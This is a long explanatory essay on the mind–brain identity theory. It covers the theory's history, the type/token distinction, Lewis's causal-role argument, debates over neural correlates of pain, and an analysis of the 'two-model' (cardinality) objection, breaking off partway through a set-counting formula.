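# The identity theory of mind and the two-model objection

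## What the identity theory claims and where it came from

The identity theory of mind is the view that mental states are identical to brain states. Few people doubt that something happens in the brain when somebody has a toothache. Identity theorists hold that the toothache *is* that brain activity, in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. The theory took its modern form in three papers from the late 1950s by the British philosopher and psychologist U. T. Place, the Austrian-born Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart of the University of Adelaide. It applies above all to experiences, the conscious states a person is in when feeling a pain, seeing a colour or seeing the orange patch that lingers after a bright light.

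One objection to the theory concerns counting, and is called the two-model objection or the cardinality objection, after the mathematical term for the number of things in a set. A neurologist's record of brain activity and a patient's report of pain belong to different models. A model here is a way of representing a phenomenon, with its own terms, measurements and rules of inference. According to the objection, a person who says "this experience is that brain state" mistakes a relation between the two models for a fact about the thing they represent. Whether the objection succeeds depends a good deal on what "is" means in that sentence.

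### What "identical" means

Identity theorists use "identical" in the strict sense, in which a thing is identical only to itself. "A is identical to B" means that "A" and "B" name one thing. Two chairs that look alike are identical only in a looser, everyday sense. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, illustrated the strict sense with the example that 7 is identical to the smallest prime number greater than 5.

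Correlation and causation both relate two different things, so a scientist who finds that a certain neural activity always accompanies pain, or always causes it, has not yet said that the activity is pain. A falling barometer is correlated with a coming storm, though neither causes the other. Smart used the example of Bill Sikes, the burglar in *Oliver Twist*. The police can correlate Sikes with a trail of footprints, but not with himself. The moon causes the tides, but Place observed in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) that nobody treats a record of tide levels as a record of the moon's phases, however well the two match.

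Composition is harder to distinguish from identity. A straw hat consists of straw, but the straw existed before the hat and will still exist if somebody pulls the hat apart. Place stated the theory in terms of composition. He compared "consciousness is a process in the brain" with sentences such as "his table is an old packing case", and noticed that one can add "and nothing else" to these. "Her hat is red and nothing else" is nonsense, because the "is" there only ascribes a quality.

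Smart wanted strict identity rather than composition. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Identity Theories*, Place admitted that he had long been confused about whether he and Smart disagreed. Identity holds in both directions, but composition does not, since a hat can consist of straw without the straw consisting of the hat. But Place argued that a description of the parts and their arrangement does refer to the same thing as a description of the whole.

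Strict identity implies Leibniz's law: if A is identical to B, whatever is true of A is true of B. In *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart accepts that if a sensation is identical to a brain process between his ears, then the sensation is between his ears too, whatever it feels like. He compares the case with a professor of anatomy who is also dean of the medical school. If the professor hiccups in lectures, so does the dean, even if a visitor knows only that the professor does. Because the visitor's ignorance doesn't make the professor and the dean two people, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* restricts the law to properties that do not depend on how anyone thinks of the thing. Critics use the law to argue against the identity theory, since one such property that the experience has and the brain state lacks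 would show that they are two things.

A claim of identity can be about kinds or particular events. The telegram "love and love and love", another of Smart's examples, contains two words if one counts types and five if one counts tokens. Token identity is the thesis that each particular mental event is identical to some particular physical event. Type identity is the thesis that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, give the example of a pain that Jones now has in her right arm. If token identity is true, that pain is a neural event, perhaps one in her somatosensory cortex, the part of the brain that deals with touch and bodily feeling. If type identity is true, the property of being a pain is itself a neural property, the same one in everyone who is in pain. Type identity implies token identity, but the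 converse fails because Jones's pain and Smith's might be brain events of quite different kinds. Place, Feigl and Smart defended type identity, and "the identity theory" without qualification usually means their view.

Both theses go naturally with physicalism, the view that everything, including minds, is physical. A physicalist need not be able to translate talk about minds into talk about physics. Nobody can translate sentences about trees into sentences about electrons and protons, as Smart remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but trees are still complicated physical mechanisms. The nearest rival is property dualism, the view that some things, such as brains, have mental properties that are not physical. A property dualist can agree that Jones's pain is an event in her cortex but add that the event's painfulness is a further, non-physical property. Type identity rules this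 out because it leaves no property of being a pain beyond the neural one.

### From Boring to Smart

Earlier materialists had made similar claims, though not always claims of identity. In the nineteenth century, Karl Vogt said that the brain secretes thought as the liver secretes bile, which makes thought a product of the brain rather than a brain process. The American psychologist E. G. Boring explicitly stated the identity theory, and apparently named it, in *The Physical Dimensions of Consciousness* (1933). He argued that a perfect correlation is an identity.

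Hardly anybody took up Boring's identity theory, and Place gave several reasons in *Identity Theories*. Psychologists had not yet found the limits of behaviourism. Few philosophers outside Vienna knew the German logician Gottlob Frege's work on how two expressions can name one thing. Boring had also combined the theory with an account of sensory qualities which, by Leibniz's law, would make some brain events literally green and others sour or putrid. In the 1997 letters in *Correspondence Between William Lyons and Ullin Place*, Place recalls visiting Boring at Harvard in 1965 and hearing that he meant to return to the subject. A colleague later looked through Boring's papers but found nothing on it.

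Feigl came to the theory from Vienna. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Feigl*, he left Munich in 1922 because of its anti-Semitism, studied in Vienna under the philosopher Moritz Schlick, and in 1924 helped found the Vienna Circle, a discussion group of scientifically minded philosophers and mathematicians. He emigrated because he saw almost no chance of a university post in Austria or Germany. He taught at Iowa from 1931 and moved in 1940 to Minnesota, where he founded a centre for the philosophy of science in 1953.

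Feigl took the core of his theory from Schlick, who had argued that the mental and the physical are two systems of concepts for one reality, not two regions of it. Feigl added a distinction between evidence and reference. A woman knows of her own headache by having it, while a physiologist knows of it through instruments and inference. Their evidence differs, but on Feigl's account their words refer to the same event. In 1934 he still thought this identity was a matter of logic, so that one could in principle translate psychology into physics. By his long 1958 essay, he regarded it as an empirical claim that science had yet to confirm.

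Place and Smart, in Adelaide, started from physical science and asked where sensations could fit. Feigl instead started from felt experience, which he thought each of us knows at first hand, and tried to find room for it in a physical account of the world. When he reissued his essay as a book, *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (Feigl, 1967), he admitted to "second and third thoughts" but still found the basic idea of one reality scientifically plausible. His version includes a duality of descriptions from the start, so it bears directly on the two-model objection, which begins from the same duality but draws a different conclusion.

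The identity theory's main rival in English-speaking universities was behaviourism. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle had analysed many mental states as dispositions to behave. On this view, believing that it will rain is roughly being ready to take an umbrella, call off a picnic, and so on. Place thought this kind of analysis was fundamentally right for knowing, believing, wanting and intending. It worked poorly for pains, dreams, mental pictures and the way things look, which he called an "intractable residue".

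Smart, a former follower of Ryle, came to think that a person who describes an after-image is making a genuine report. A behaviourist could treat an itch as a tendency to scratch, or the words "I am in pain" as a sophisticated sort of wince. But a person lying still can notice an after-image blur at the edges and describe it, and the description seems to be true or false of something. If it is a genuine report, the person must be reporting something. Dualists say this is a non-physical event. Smart found it unbelievable that physics would eventually explain everything except sensations, and he also thought dualism needlessly complicated. The remaining possibility was that the person is reporting a process in the brain.

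In *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*, Crawford argues that textbooks often misdescribe the Vienna behaviourists. In the textbook account, behaviourists claimed that mental terms mean something about behaviour, and identity theorists replaced this claim about meaning with a claim about what exists. But Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, two of the behaviourists in the textbooks, never confined themselves to meanings. Hempel's 1935 rendering of "Paul has a toothache" included Paul's blood pressure and events in his central nervous system, which nobody could derive from the meaning of "toothache". Their physicalism was a thesis about the language of science, and they disowned any doctrine about whether the world is fundamentally material. The textbook account fits Ryle better, and it was Ryle's behaviourism that Place and Smart were trying to repair.

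They did so in Smart's department at Adelaide, where Place was teaching in 1954. The discussions included C. B. Martin, a persistent critic of the idea, and D. A. T. Gasking, who was visiting from Melbourne. Smart still sided with Ryle. The *British Journal of Psychology* received Place's paper that November and printed it in 1956. In it, Place thanked Smart for his encouragement in "what often seemed a lost cause". Smart changed his mind in the autumn of 1957, while he was teaching a graduate class on Ryle and Wittgenstein at Princeton. He defended the theory to the class and asked for objections, and his 1959 paper answers eight of them. Place told Lyons forty years later that his own paper "would have sunk without trace" if Smart had not introduced it to philosophers.

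According to Place's later account, the three founders agreed on the essentials. They held that experiences are nothing but brain processes of some kind that nobody had yet specified. They also held that this claim is not true by definition and that establishing it depends at least partly on observation. They applied it only to the conscious side of mental life, so beliefs and desires needed a different account.

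### Meaning, reference and discovery

Critics objected that "pain" does not mean "brain process". The founders replied that they had never thought it did, and Place gave three reasons why it could not. People can describe their sensations without knowing that they have brains. They check statements about sensations differently from statements about brain processes. And a person who says "he has a pain but there is nothing going on in his brain" may be mistaken but does not contradict himself. Place denied that any of this shows that sensations and brain processes are two things rather than one.

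The denial rests on Frege's distinction between the sense of an expression, roughly its meaning, and its reference, the thing it picks out. "The morning star" means something like "the very bright body in the sky before sunrise", and "the evening star" means something like "the very bright body in the sky after sunset", but both expressions refer to the planet Venus. Smart imagined a nation of late risers who have never seen the morning star and have no name for it. When they talk about the evening star, they are talking about the planet that early risers know as the morning star. In the same way, a peasant who has never heard of neurons can say true things about his aches even if those aches are brain processes. So could Aristotle, who believed that the brain cools the body.

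Place and Smart preferred lightning to Venus as an example of how people discover such identities, since Venus looks much the same at both ends of the night. Anyone can see a flash of lightning, but it took theory and experiment to establish that it is a motion of electric charges, and nobody will ever see a charge by looking more closely. Place thought that introspection was in the same position, since closer attention to a pain will never reveal impulses crossing synapses. Smart cautioned that by "lightning" he meant the public event in the sky, not how it looks to an observer. The look is a further event, which the discharge causes and which, on his theory, is a state of the observer's brain. Pain involves no public event that can be separated from the feeling in this way, and this limits how much the comparison can prove.

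The founders called the identity a discovery because no one could work it out from the meanings of words. They also called it contingent, meaning that it is true but might have been false, and they thought the two went together. Saul Kripke separated them in the early 1970s. Polger explains in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* that most later identity theorists follow Kripke in holding that a statement can be both necessary and a discovery. It took observation to establish that the morning star is the evening star, yet both are Venus, and Venus could not have failed to be itself. Likewise, if "pain is brain state B" is true, it could not have been false, but people still have to find out whether it is true.

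### The argument from causal roles

In the 1960s David Armstrong in Australia and David Lewis in the United States found a second route to the theory. Armstrong thought that the behaviourists had been right to connect mental states with behaviour and wrong to equate the two. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) he defined a mental state as a state of the person apt to produce certain kinds of behaviour, and he left it to science to find out what that inner state is. Lewis, in a paper of 1966, defined each kind of experience by its causal role, meaning its typical causes as well as its typical effects. Damage to the body brings pain on, and pain produces distress and an effort to get away from whatever is doing the damage. Everyday psychology supplies this role, and neuroscience looks for the state that fills it. With "R" for the role, the argument that Gozzano and Hill draw from Lewis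 comes to this:

1. Pain is the state that fills causal role R.
2. Brain state B is the state that fills causal role R.
3. Therefore pain is brain state B.

A detective reasons in the same way. The burglar is whoever took the silver, Sikes alone took the silver, so the burglar is Sikes. Lewis held that anyone who understands the word "pain" can know the first line of his argument about pain without an experiment. The second line has to be tested by experiment. The third follows because identity is transitive, meaning that if A is identical to C and C is identical to B, then A is identical to B.

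Lewis later explained that the role comes from common sense. He treated common-sense platitudes about pain, belief, desire and other mental states as a theory, and its mental words as names for whatever states make the theory true. Following a method of the logician F. P. Ramsey, one can replace those words with variables. In a very small example, with X for "pain" and Y for "distress", injury causes a state X, X causes a state Y, and the two together make a person pull the hand away. This description contains no mental words. If a pair of brain states fits it, and nothing else does, then those brain states are pain and distress.

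This argument doesn't need to appeal to simplicity, because its two premises together imply the identity. It also covers more mental states than the first argument. Beliefs and desires have causal roles just as pains do, so Armstrong extended the identity theory to all mental states, and Smart came to agree with him. Place never agreed, and continued to think of a belief as a disposition, which depends on the state of the brain without being identical to it. He compared it to the horsepower of a car.

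Because the argument is valid, anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. John Eccles, a neurophysiologist and dualist, would have rejected the second because he thought that something non-physical fills part of the causal role. The first premise is more open to objection because it defines pain by its causal role. Someone who thinks that pain is primarily a way of feeling will reply that a state could fill that role without hurting. Smart conceded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the original theory perhaps deals more directly with reports of immediate experience.

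The second premise also assumes that a single kind of brain state fills the role in everything that feels pain. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that this is very unlikely because the brains of different animals differ so much. Many philosophers moved to functionalism, which defines a mental state by its role and allows different physical states to fill that role in different creatures. The identity theory had been the standard solution to the mind–body problem in the early 1960s, but Gozzano and Hill write that philosophers had "summarily abandoned" it by the end of the decade. Few of them returned to dualism. The theory still had defenders, including Christopher Hill from the early 1980s and David Papineau, Brian McLaughlin and Thomas Polger in the 2000s. Polger reread Smart's paper fifty years after its publication and concluded that an identity theorist today should hold more or less what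 Smart held in 1959, though he considered the strict identification of sensations with brain processes still a minority view.

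## Stating an identity claim precisely enough to test

The stock example of a mind–brain identity is "pain is C-fibre firing". Taken literally, it is false, and Roland Puccetti attacked it in *The Great C-Fiber Myth* (1977). Most philosophers who use the phrase mean it as a placeholder for whatever neuroscientists eventually find. But nobody can test a placeholder, and replacing it with a testable claim requires deciding what counts as the pain and what counts as the neural item.

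### Why C-fibres are the wrong candidate

C-fibres are the thinnest fibres in the body's nerves. The sensory ones run from the skin and other tissues to the spinal cord. C-fibres lack myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals in other fibres, and *Omega-Conotoxins as Experimental Tools and Therapeutics in Pain Management* gives their speed as 0.5 to 1.2 metres per second. Other pain-related fibres, called Aδ-fibres, have myelin and conduct at 12 to 36 metres per second. Activity in Aδ-fibres leads to a pricking "first pain" that is easy to locate, while activity in C-fibres leads to a burning or dull "second pain" that is not. Both kinds of fibre end in the dorsal horn, at the back of the spinal cord, where other neurons relay the signal to the brain.

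Suppose somebody touches a hot tile with a toe, about a metre from the spinal cord. *Conduction Properties Distinguish Unmyelinated Sympathetic Efferent Fibers and Unmyelinated Primary Afferent Fibers* reports an average speed of 0.95 metres per second for monkey C-fibres that respond to mechanical stimuli. At that speed the signal takes about a second to reach the cord, while an Aδ signal takes less than a tenth of a second. For most of that second, the C-fibres are firing but the burning pain has not begun. Since the firing and the pain begin at different times, they are not identical, by Leibniz's law.

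C-fibres also fire when nothing hurts. Some respond to slow, gentle stroking of the skin (Birznieks, 2025, *C‐tactile afferents*). Others carry signals outward from the sympathetic nervous system and are not sensory. *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception* reports recordings from 38 C-fibres in three people with congenital insensitivity to pain. Ten responded to temperature, five responded to light mechanical contact, and 23 were sympathetic. None behaved like a nociceptor, a sensory neuron that responds to damaging or potentially damaging stimuli.

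An identity theorist could retreat to "pain is the firing of C-nociceptors", but the missing nociceptors in those three people support this only as a claim about what normally causes pain. Sharp pain has a different source. Bouchatta, Thorell and colleagues (2026), in *Coding of mechanical pain by myelinated and unmyelinated nociceptors*, found that myelinated nociceptors signal it rapidly and reliably in human skin. Researchers have detected nociceptive signals in patients under anaesthesia, according to *The Consciousness of Pain*. Conversely, people feel pain in limbs they have lost, which *Pain Perception and Modulation* uses to show that pain need not result from nociceptor activity. The International Association for the Study of Pain now includes this note with its definition of pain: "Pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons."

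### Which experience

The word "pain" covers the pain of a bee sting, a cramp and a migraine. Is pain the kind, and bee-sting pain an instance of it, or is bee-sting pain itself a kind, with the pain of each sting as an instance? Polák and Marvan (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, complain that neither philosophers nor neuroscientists give a settled answer, and propose a hierarchy. Very general kinds of experience, such as pain, taste and visual perception, are at the top. Pain divides into sharp, throbbing, burning, cramping and shooting pains, and each of these divides further. The lower a kind is in the hierarchy, the more closely its instances resemble one another.

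What kind of experience something is depends only on how it feels. Similarly, a coffee taster can sort coffees by taste without knowing how they were made. The phrase "the sharp pain of a needle" mentions a cause only as a convenient label for a feeling. If someone pricks you with a needle and later with a knife, and you notice no difference in how the pains feel, they are the same kind of pain.

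They belong to what Polák and Marvan call a minimal type, a kind whose instances the subject can barely tell apart or cannot tell apart at all. Someone given twenty pulses of heat, each very slightly hotter than the one before, may be unable to distinguish any pulse from its neighbour and still find the last much worse than the first. If being indistinguishable were enough to put neighbouring pains in one kind, all twenty would belong to it, including two that plainly feel different. Sameness of kind has to be transitive and being indistinguishable isn't, so minimal types, the bottom of the hierarchy, need a better definition before anyone can base an identity claim on them.

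Intermediate levels of generality are easier to work with. Burning pain, for example, recurs often enough for researchers to compare many instances, and varies less than pain in general. Whatever level they choose for the mental kind, the neural kind has to be equally general. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) point out how easy it is to mismatch the two. If researchers sort mental states coarsely and brain states finely, a single mental state will seem to go with many brain states only because of how they sorted them.

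### Which neural item

One could identify burning pain with a region of the brain, with the activation of that region, or with a mechanism located in it. A region is a poor choice because it is still there when the pain has gone. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”*, compares a neural system to a washing machine, which exists whatever setting it is on and may have a setting its owner never uses. Similarly, someone who never tastes jackfruit may still have a neural system capable of the state that goes with tasting it. An anaesthetist already knows that a patient can feel pain and wants to know whether the patient is in pain now.

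Activation is better, since it starts and stops. But the same area can do different things, so "activity in area X" doesn't specify the kind of activity. Polák and Marvan therefore identify a kind of experience with a kind of mechanism, meaning the neural process that is sufficient for it, wherever in the brain it runs. Location is a good guide for researchers, who could make no progress if the activity that goes with seeing appeared in a different place in every experiment. But it doesn't define the kind, because a mechanism may shift somewhat after an injury and remain the same mechanism. For pain, their candidate is the activation of the central nociceptive system, which probably includes parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the front half of the insular cortex, a fold deep in the side of the brain.

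### Three definitions of a neural correlate

Researchers look for an experience's neural correlate to find out which brain activity belongs to it, and what they accept as a correlate depends on how they define the term. Francis Crick, the molecular biologist who popularised the term, suggested in *The Astonishing Hypothesis* that a person sees red if and only if certain neurons behave in a certain way. This condition is too strict if it refers to particular cells, since neurons die all the time and nobody notices any change in what red looks like.

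Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, dropped the necessity requirement. He defined a neural correlate as a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness, so that under conditions C a given state of the system is sufficient for the corresponding conscious state. Kleiner (2025), in *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, still treats this definition as canonical, together with earlier work by Crick and Christof Koch.

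"Sufficient" allows for two systems, either of which can produce pain without the other. "Minimal" excludes irrelevant tissue. The state of your whole brain is sufficient for the pain you are in, but equally for the music you are hearing, and it may never occur again. "Conditions C" specifies the range of cases in which the correlation has to hold. Everyday cases are not enough, because in ordinary vision even activity in the retina matches what a person sees. Chalmers therefore includes unusual stimuli and limited stimulation of the brain. When experimenters showed a different image to each of a monkey's eyes, many cells in the primary visual cortex kept responding to the image that the monkey's bar presses indicated it was not seeing, but almost none of the relevant cells in the inferior temporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, did. That counts against the primary visual cortex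 as the correlate, although the two areas would have seemed equally good candidates in ordinary vision.

Chalmers excludes cases of brain damage because a lesion can change the brain so much that a former correlate stops being one. Hardly anyone thinks that an inferior temporal cortex removed from the brain would see anything, even if someone put it in the right state. Chalmers distinguishes the core correlate, which most researchers are looking for, from the total correlate, which includes everything physically required for the experience.

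The jar case is serious for an identity theorist because if the kind of activity N *is* burning pain, then every instance of N is a burning pain, in any conditions. If a core correlate could occur in a jar without any experience, it would be sufficient for the experience only in combination with other conditions, and by Leibniz's law it couldn't be the experience. The identity theorist has to include those conditions in N or argue that the isolated tissue could not really produce N.

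Dropping necessity also has a drawback, so Fink tries to restore necessity in his revision. Spitting in the street is sufficient for a fine, he says, but you cannot conclude that a man who didn't spit wasn't fined, since he may have jaywalked. Likewise, if several neural states are each merely sufficient for pain, failing to find one of them in an anaesthetised patient doesn't show that the patient feels nothing.

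Theories also become hard to test against each other. According to the recurrent processing theory, consciousness depends on signals fed back from later to earlier stages of processing. According to the integrated information theory, it depends on how much information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. Fink argues that a silent brain that could still become active might be conscious on the integrated information theory but could not be on the recurrent processing theory. But if each theory offers only one sufficient condition among others, even finding out whether such a brain is conscious would not rule out either theory.

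Fink's solution is to treat particular events and kinds differently. Each particular neural event must be minimally sufficient for a particular experience, but none is necessary. The neural events that go with one kind of experience, however, share some bundle of features that no other neural events have, and an event must have that bundle to be a neural correlate of that kind. This necessity is a law of nature, which researchers have to discover. Individual neurons can die, and different ones can be involved on different days, as long as the shared features remain. If the features are absent, one may conclude that the experience is absent too. Fink accepts that such a bundle might not exist, because consciousness might not match any reasonable way of sorting neural events.

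Polák and Marvan amend Fink's formula in two ways. They replace his bundle of features with a neural mechanism specific to the kind of experience, arguing that a general feature such as recurrent processing could not distinguish a pain from a sour taste. This objection applies more to Fink's examples than to his formula, which already ties the features to one kind of experience. They also weaken "necessary" to "sufficient" to avoid committing themselves to a law of nature at the level of kinds.

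The weakening is odd in a defence of type identity. If burning pain is mechanism M, then nothing is a burning pain unless M is active, so M is necessary. Polák and Marvan themselves expect the finished science to contain correlations that run in both directions. Their definition can be used to gather evidence, but the claim that the evidence is meant to support needs the necessity that Fink included.

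### Causes, effects and the experience itself

Even a good definition will not help a researcher who mistakes a cause of the experience for its correlate. Polák and Marvan separate the two using a distinction from the philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Tim Bayne. Horizontal relations are causal and hold between neural events at successive times. For example, C-fibre firing leads to activity in the central nociceptive system, which leads to further activity, for instance in areas that control speech. The vertical relation holds between one of those neural events and the experience that occurs with it. C-fibre firing belongs early in the horizontal series, but it could be mistaken for a neural correlate because it regularly causes some pains, and regular causes correlate with their effects.

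What is the vertical relation? Many neuroscientists describe it as causal too, and Polák and Marvan quote one group who write that the neural substrates of an experience "are directly *causing*, or are *identical with*" it. It cannot be both, because nothing causes itself. They go on to argue that a physicalist cannot choose causation:

1. Suppose that neural process N causes experience P.
2. A cause is always distinct from its effect, so P is not N.
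3. If physicalism is true, some neural process implements P, which means roughly that P occurs by virtue of it.
4. Since P is not N, the process that implements P is a different one, N*.
5. N* is then the real neural correlate of P, and N is merely one of its causes.

The argument gives the right result for C-fibres. Their firing causes the pain, so there must be a second process, and there is one in the brain. The doubtful step is the fourth, because P's being different from N doesn't imply that something other than N implements P. The straw hat, for example, is arguably not identical to the straw it consists of. A physicalist could say that N both causes and implements P, which would make N* unnecessary.

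Closing this gap requires the premise that nothing causes what it implements, which seems right. A hatter causes a straw hat by plaiting the straw, but the straw itself does not cause the hat. A cause can also end before its effect begins, whereas whatever implements an experience must be present for as long as the experience lasts. With this premise, the argument also blocks the reply that N* in turn causes P. Anyone who says this will need a third process to implement P, then a fourth, until one of them is related to the experience in some way other than by causing it.

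The argument depends on physicalism, as Polák and Marvan acknowledge. A property dualist can hold that neural activity causes a non-physical property and that no neural process implements it. The argument also does not establish identity, since a physicalist could still say that N* constitutes or realizes the experience without being identical to it. Experiments on the brain are of little use in deciding whether neural activity causes an experience or is identical to it. If a surgeon stimulates a point in the insular cortex and the patient reports a burning pain, the surgeon has caused the pain by causing some neural activity. We would expect this result whether that activity causes the pain or is the pain.

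### Whether "brain state" means anything

All this assumes that there are neural kinds for experiences to be identical to. Bechtel and Mundale call the notion of a brain state "something of a philosopher's fiction". They are criticizing Putnam, who treated brain states as physical-chemical states of the brain and never said how to tell one from another. They argue that neuroscientists study something closer to activity in the same brain part or group of parts. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas according to the types and layering of its cells, and his map is still in use. Later researchers added criteria such as which areas are connected and how the visual field is laid out across each area, and found 32 visual areas in macaques. Researchers use psychological function and comparisons with other species to guide much of this mapping.

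In *What Is a Brain State?* (2006), Brown agrees that Putnam's notion was a mistake but thinks "activity in a part" is too vague to replace it. Knowing that a water pump's handle moves whenever water comes out does not explain how the pump works. Brown also had to answer Polger, who wrote in a 2004 book that we lack even a rough idea of where one brain state ends and another begins. In Polger's view, brain scans don't supply one, because they show which areas are statistically more active during a task. Defining a brain state that way is like defining a cricket match by whatever happened unusually often at last year's matches, which would include the spectators' snacks and omit a rare but important piece of play.

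Feigl had guessed that neuroscience might be ready to replace the dummy phrase by 3000. Brown thinks it has been ready since about 1990. He proposes that a brain state is a group of neurons firing at the same time and frequency. His best evidence comes from the neuroscientist Wolf Singer, whose team recorded from four groups of cells in a cat's visual cortex, each tuned to lines at particular angles. An upright bar of light made groups 1 and 3 fire in synchrony, and a tilted bar did the same for groups 2 and 4. When the two bars overlapped, all four groups responded. As the bars moved apart, the cells split into two assemblies, each synchronized within itself but not with the other. The timing showed that there were two states, which an observer could not have told from knowing only that all four groups were active.

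Brown separates brain states in this sense from "states of the brain", such as being awake or dreaming, which he thinks depend on the brain's chemistry. On his account, brain states occur only against such a background. He cites a finding that the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, hovers between silence and epileptic activity once it is isolated from the rest of the brain. An identity theorist can therefore reply that if the isolated tissue in the jar cannot produce the normal pattern of firing, it is not a case of the pattern without the experience. Whether the tissue involved in pain is limited in this way is an empirical question.

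Brown's proposal is a real advance on "C-fibre firing" for counting brain states, but it helps less with identifying which one is pain. Synchronous firing in the same frequency band occurs both when an animal sees a bar and when it dreams, so synchrony alone can't pick out burning pain. The identity claim would also have to specify which neurons take part and in what pattern. Brown concedes that the theory is not established, and that tracing the boundaries of a single state would mean recording from a large share of its neurons, which was beyond the technology of 2006. Still, he disagrees with Bechtel and Mundale less than the word "fiction" suggests. All three reject Putnam's undefined physical-chemical states and think neuroscientists have a workable way of sorting what the brain does.

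Polák and Marvan think that researchers should classify experiences and neural processes together, adjusting each classification to fit the other, because classifications made separately would probably never match. This is sensible while researchers are still looking for an identity. But if they keep adjusting the neural kind until it fits every report of burning pain, no report can count against the identity. To test it, they eventually have to define the neural kind by features they can recognise without asking anyone what they feel, and then look at new cases.

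### The pain claim rewritten

"Pain is C-fibre firing" can now give way to this:

*A human being feels burning pain when, and only when, mechanism M is active in that person's brain. M is a particular pattern of activity in the central nociceptive system, which an observer can identify without knowing what the person feels. The activity of M is neither a cause nor an effect of the burning pain. It is the burning pain.*

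Nobody has yet described M in enough detail to complete the second sentence, but it is clear what would count against a proposed M. If the reports were reliable, one person with M active and no burning pain would refute the claim, and so would one person with burning pain and no M. A burning pain that regularly began after M, or outlasted it, would show that M was part of the horizontal series, as C-fibre firing turned out to be. If part of M were enough for the pain, M would include too much. A burning pain in a missing foot is no longer a problem, since the claim implies only that M is active in the brain. The last sentence is the hardest to test, because two separate things that always occurred together would pass all the same tests.

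## The two-model objection: two things, or one thing described twice?

Suppose neuroscientists do find mechanism M, and people feel burning pain whenever M is active and at no other time. The scientists would then have a list of the times when their instruments detected M activity and a matching list of the times when people reported burning pain. An identity theorist thinks both are lists of the same events. The two-model objection is that no amount of matching could show this, because the scientists had two separate lists before they recorded anything.

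### The objection in steps

Each list belongs to a model. The neural model has terms such as "firing rate" and "insular cortex", measurements in millivolts and milliseconds, and rules of inference from physics and physiology. The experiential model has terms such as "burning" and "worse than yesterday", and its data come from introspection and report. Feigl gives the example of a doctor who asks whether you have a pain in your chest. The doctor can test for the pain from the outside, but you answer from having it. The objection then goes like this:

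1. People represent what happens in someone with a burning pain by means of two models. They build one from the readings of instruments and the other from introspection and report.
2. The sentence "this burning pain is the activity of M" takes one term from each model.
3. The separation between the two terms is therefore in place before any evidence about pain or M arrives.
4. A term has a meaning only within its own model, so a sentence that combines terms from two models can only be about how the models are related.
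5. The identity sentence is therefore about two models, not about a thing that they represent.
6. Two models are not one model, so the sentence is false if anyone means it as a strict identity.

Steps 1 to 3 are true, but something similar is true of every informative identity statement. In *Identity Theories*, Place contrasts "x is x", which is uninformative, with the statement that Bill Lycan is the American philosopher whom Place first met in Sydney in 1983. The statement about Lycan is informative because it uses two different expressions for one man. So a difference between the two terms does not count against an identity statement.

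Step 4 confuses the model a term belongs to with the thing the term stands for. "Burning" belongs to the patient's vocabulary, but a patient who uses the word is talking about a pain. A sentence like "the neurologist's record matches the patient's diary" is about models. It could be true even if "the burning pain is the activity of M" were false, since the record might match the diary because M causes the pain. The two sentences therefore don't mean the same thing.

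A defender of step 4 could reply that no scientific term stands for anything outside its model. But then "lightning is an electrical discharge" is also only about models, and the objection gives us no more reason to doubt the identity theory than to doubt this claim about lightning.

Feigl, who thought that the two conceptual systems describe one reality, first posed the mind–body question by asking how felt experiences are related to states of the nervous system. He then reworded it to ask how talk about felt experiences is related to the language of neurophysiology. Someone persuaded by the two-model objection would allow only the question about language. But on Feigl's account the two vocabularies have the same reference, and since reference is a relation between a word and a thing, asking what the vocabularies refer to is also asking about things.

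Feigl first called his theory "double language" and later "double knowledge", a change that Rojas Lizama (2022) traces. According to *Feigl's Double Knowledge of Raw Feels*, an article on the philosophy and science website Closer To Truth, he preferred the later name because the earlier one suggested the kind of translation that he had given up. "Double knowledge" puts the duality in how people come to know about an event. Philosophers of Feigl's day used the name "autocerebroscope" for an imagined instrument that shows you your own brain activity. If you used one while in pain, you would know about the pain by having it and about the activity by watching a screen. These would be different kinds of knowledge, even though one person had both.

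This does not support Feigl's view, because you would be in the same position if the screen showed something that only accompanies your pain. Whether the pain and the activity are one thing or two, people will feel pain and scanners will detect neurons. We should expect two models either way, so having two models is not evidence for either view.

Place argued in *Identity Theories* that we keep two independent concepts of one kind of thing only where common observation doesn't reveal that both apply, as with water and H₂O before modern chemistry. If every table were a packing case and everybody could see that it was, he said, being a packing case would be part of what we meant by "table", and the two concepts wouldn't be independent. If Place is right, the separation in step 3 reflects the order in which people learned things.

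The objection has a second use, against people who ask how neural activity *produces* experience. Their question assumes that one thing produces another, but there may be only one thing, described in two ways. This use is more modest because it requires only pointing out the assumption, not showing that there is one thing.

### Counting descriptions and counting things

The sentence "a = b" is true when the set of things that "a" and "b" refer to, {a, b}, has exactly one member. Writing a member twice doesn't add to a set, so {Venus, Venus} is just {Venus}. The set of expressions, {"the morning star", "the evening star"}, has two members. These totals don't conflict, because one is a number of phrases and the other a number of planets. In step 6, the objector counts two models and then treats this as the number of things the models represent.

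The mind–brain case is larger than the case of Venus. As Place observes in *Identity Theories*, identity theorists are concerned with two whole classes of descriptions, one of experiences in general and one of the corresponding brain processes. Suppose that researchers manage to pair ten kinds of experience with ten kinds of neural activity, one to one. Let E be the set of things that the ten experiential terms refer to, and N the set of things that the ten neural terms refer to. Then the total number of kinds is

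|E ∪ N| = |E| + |N| − |E ∩ N|

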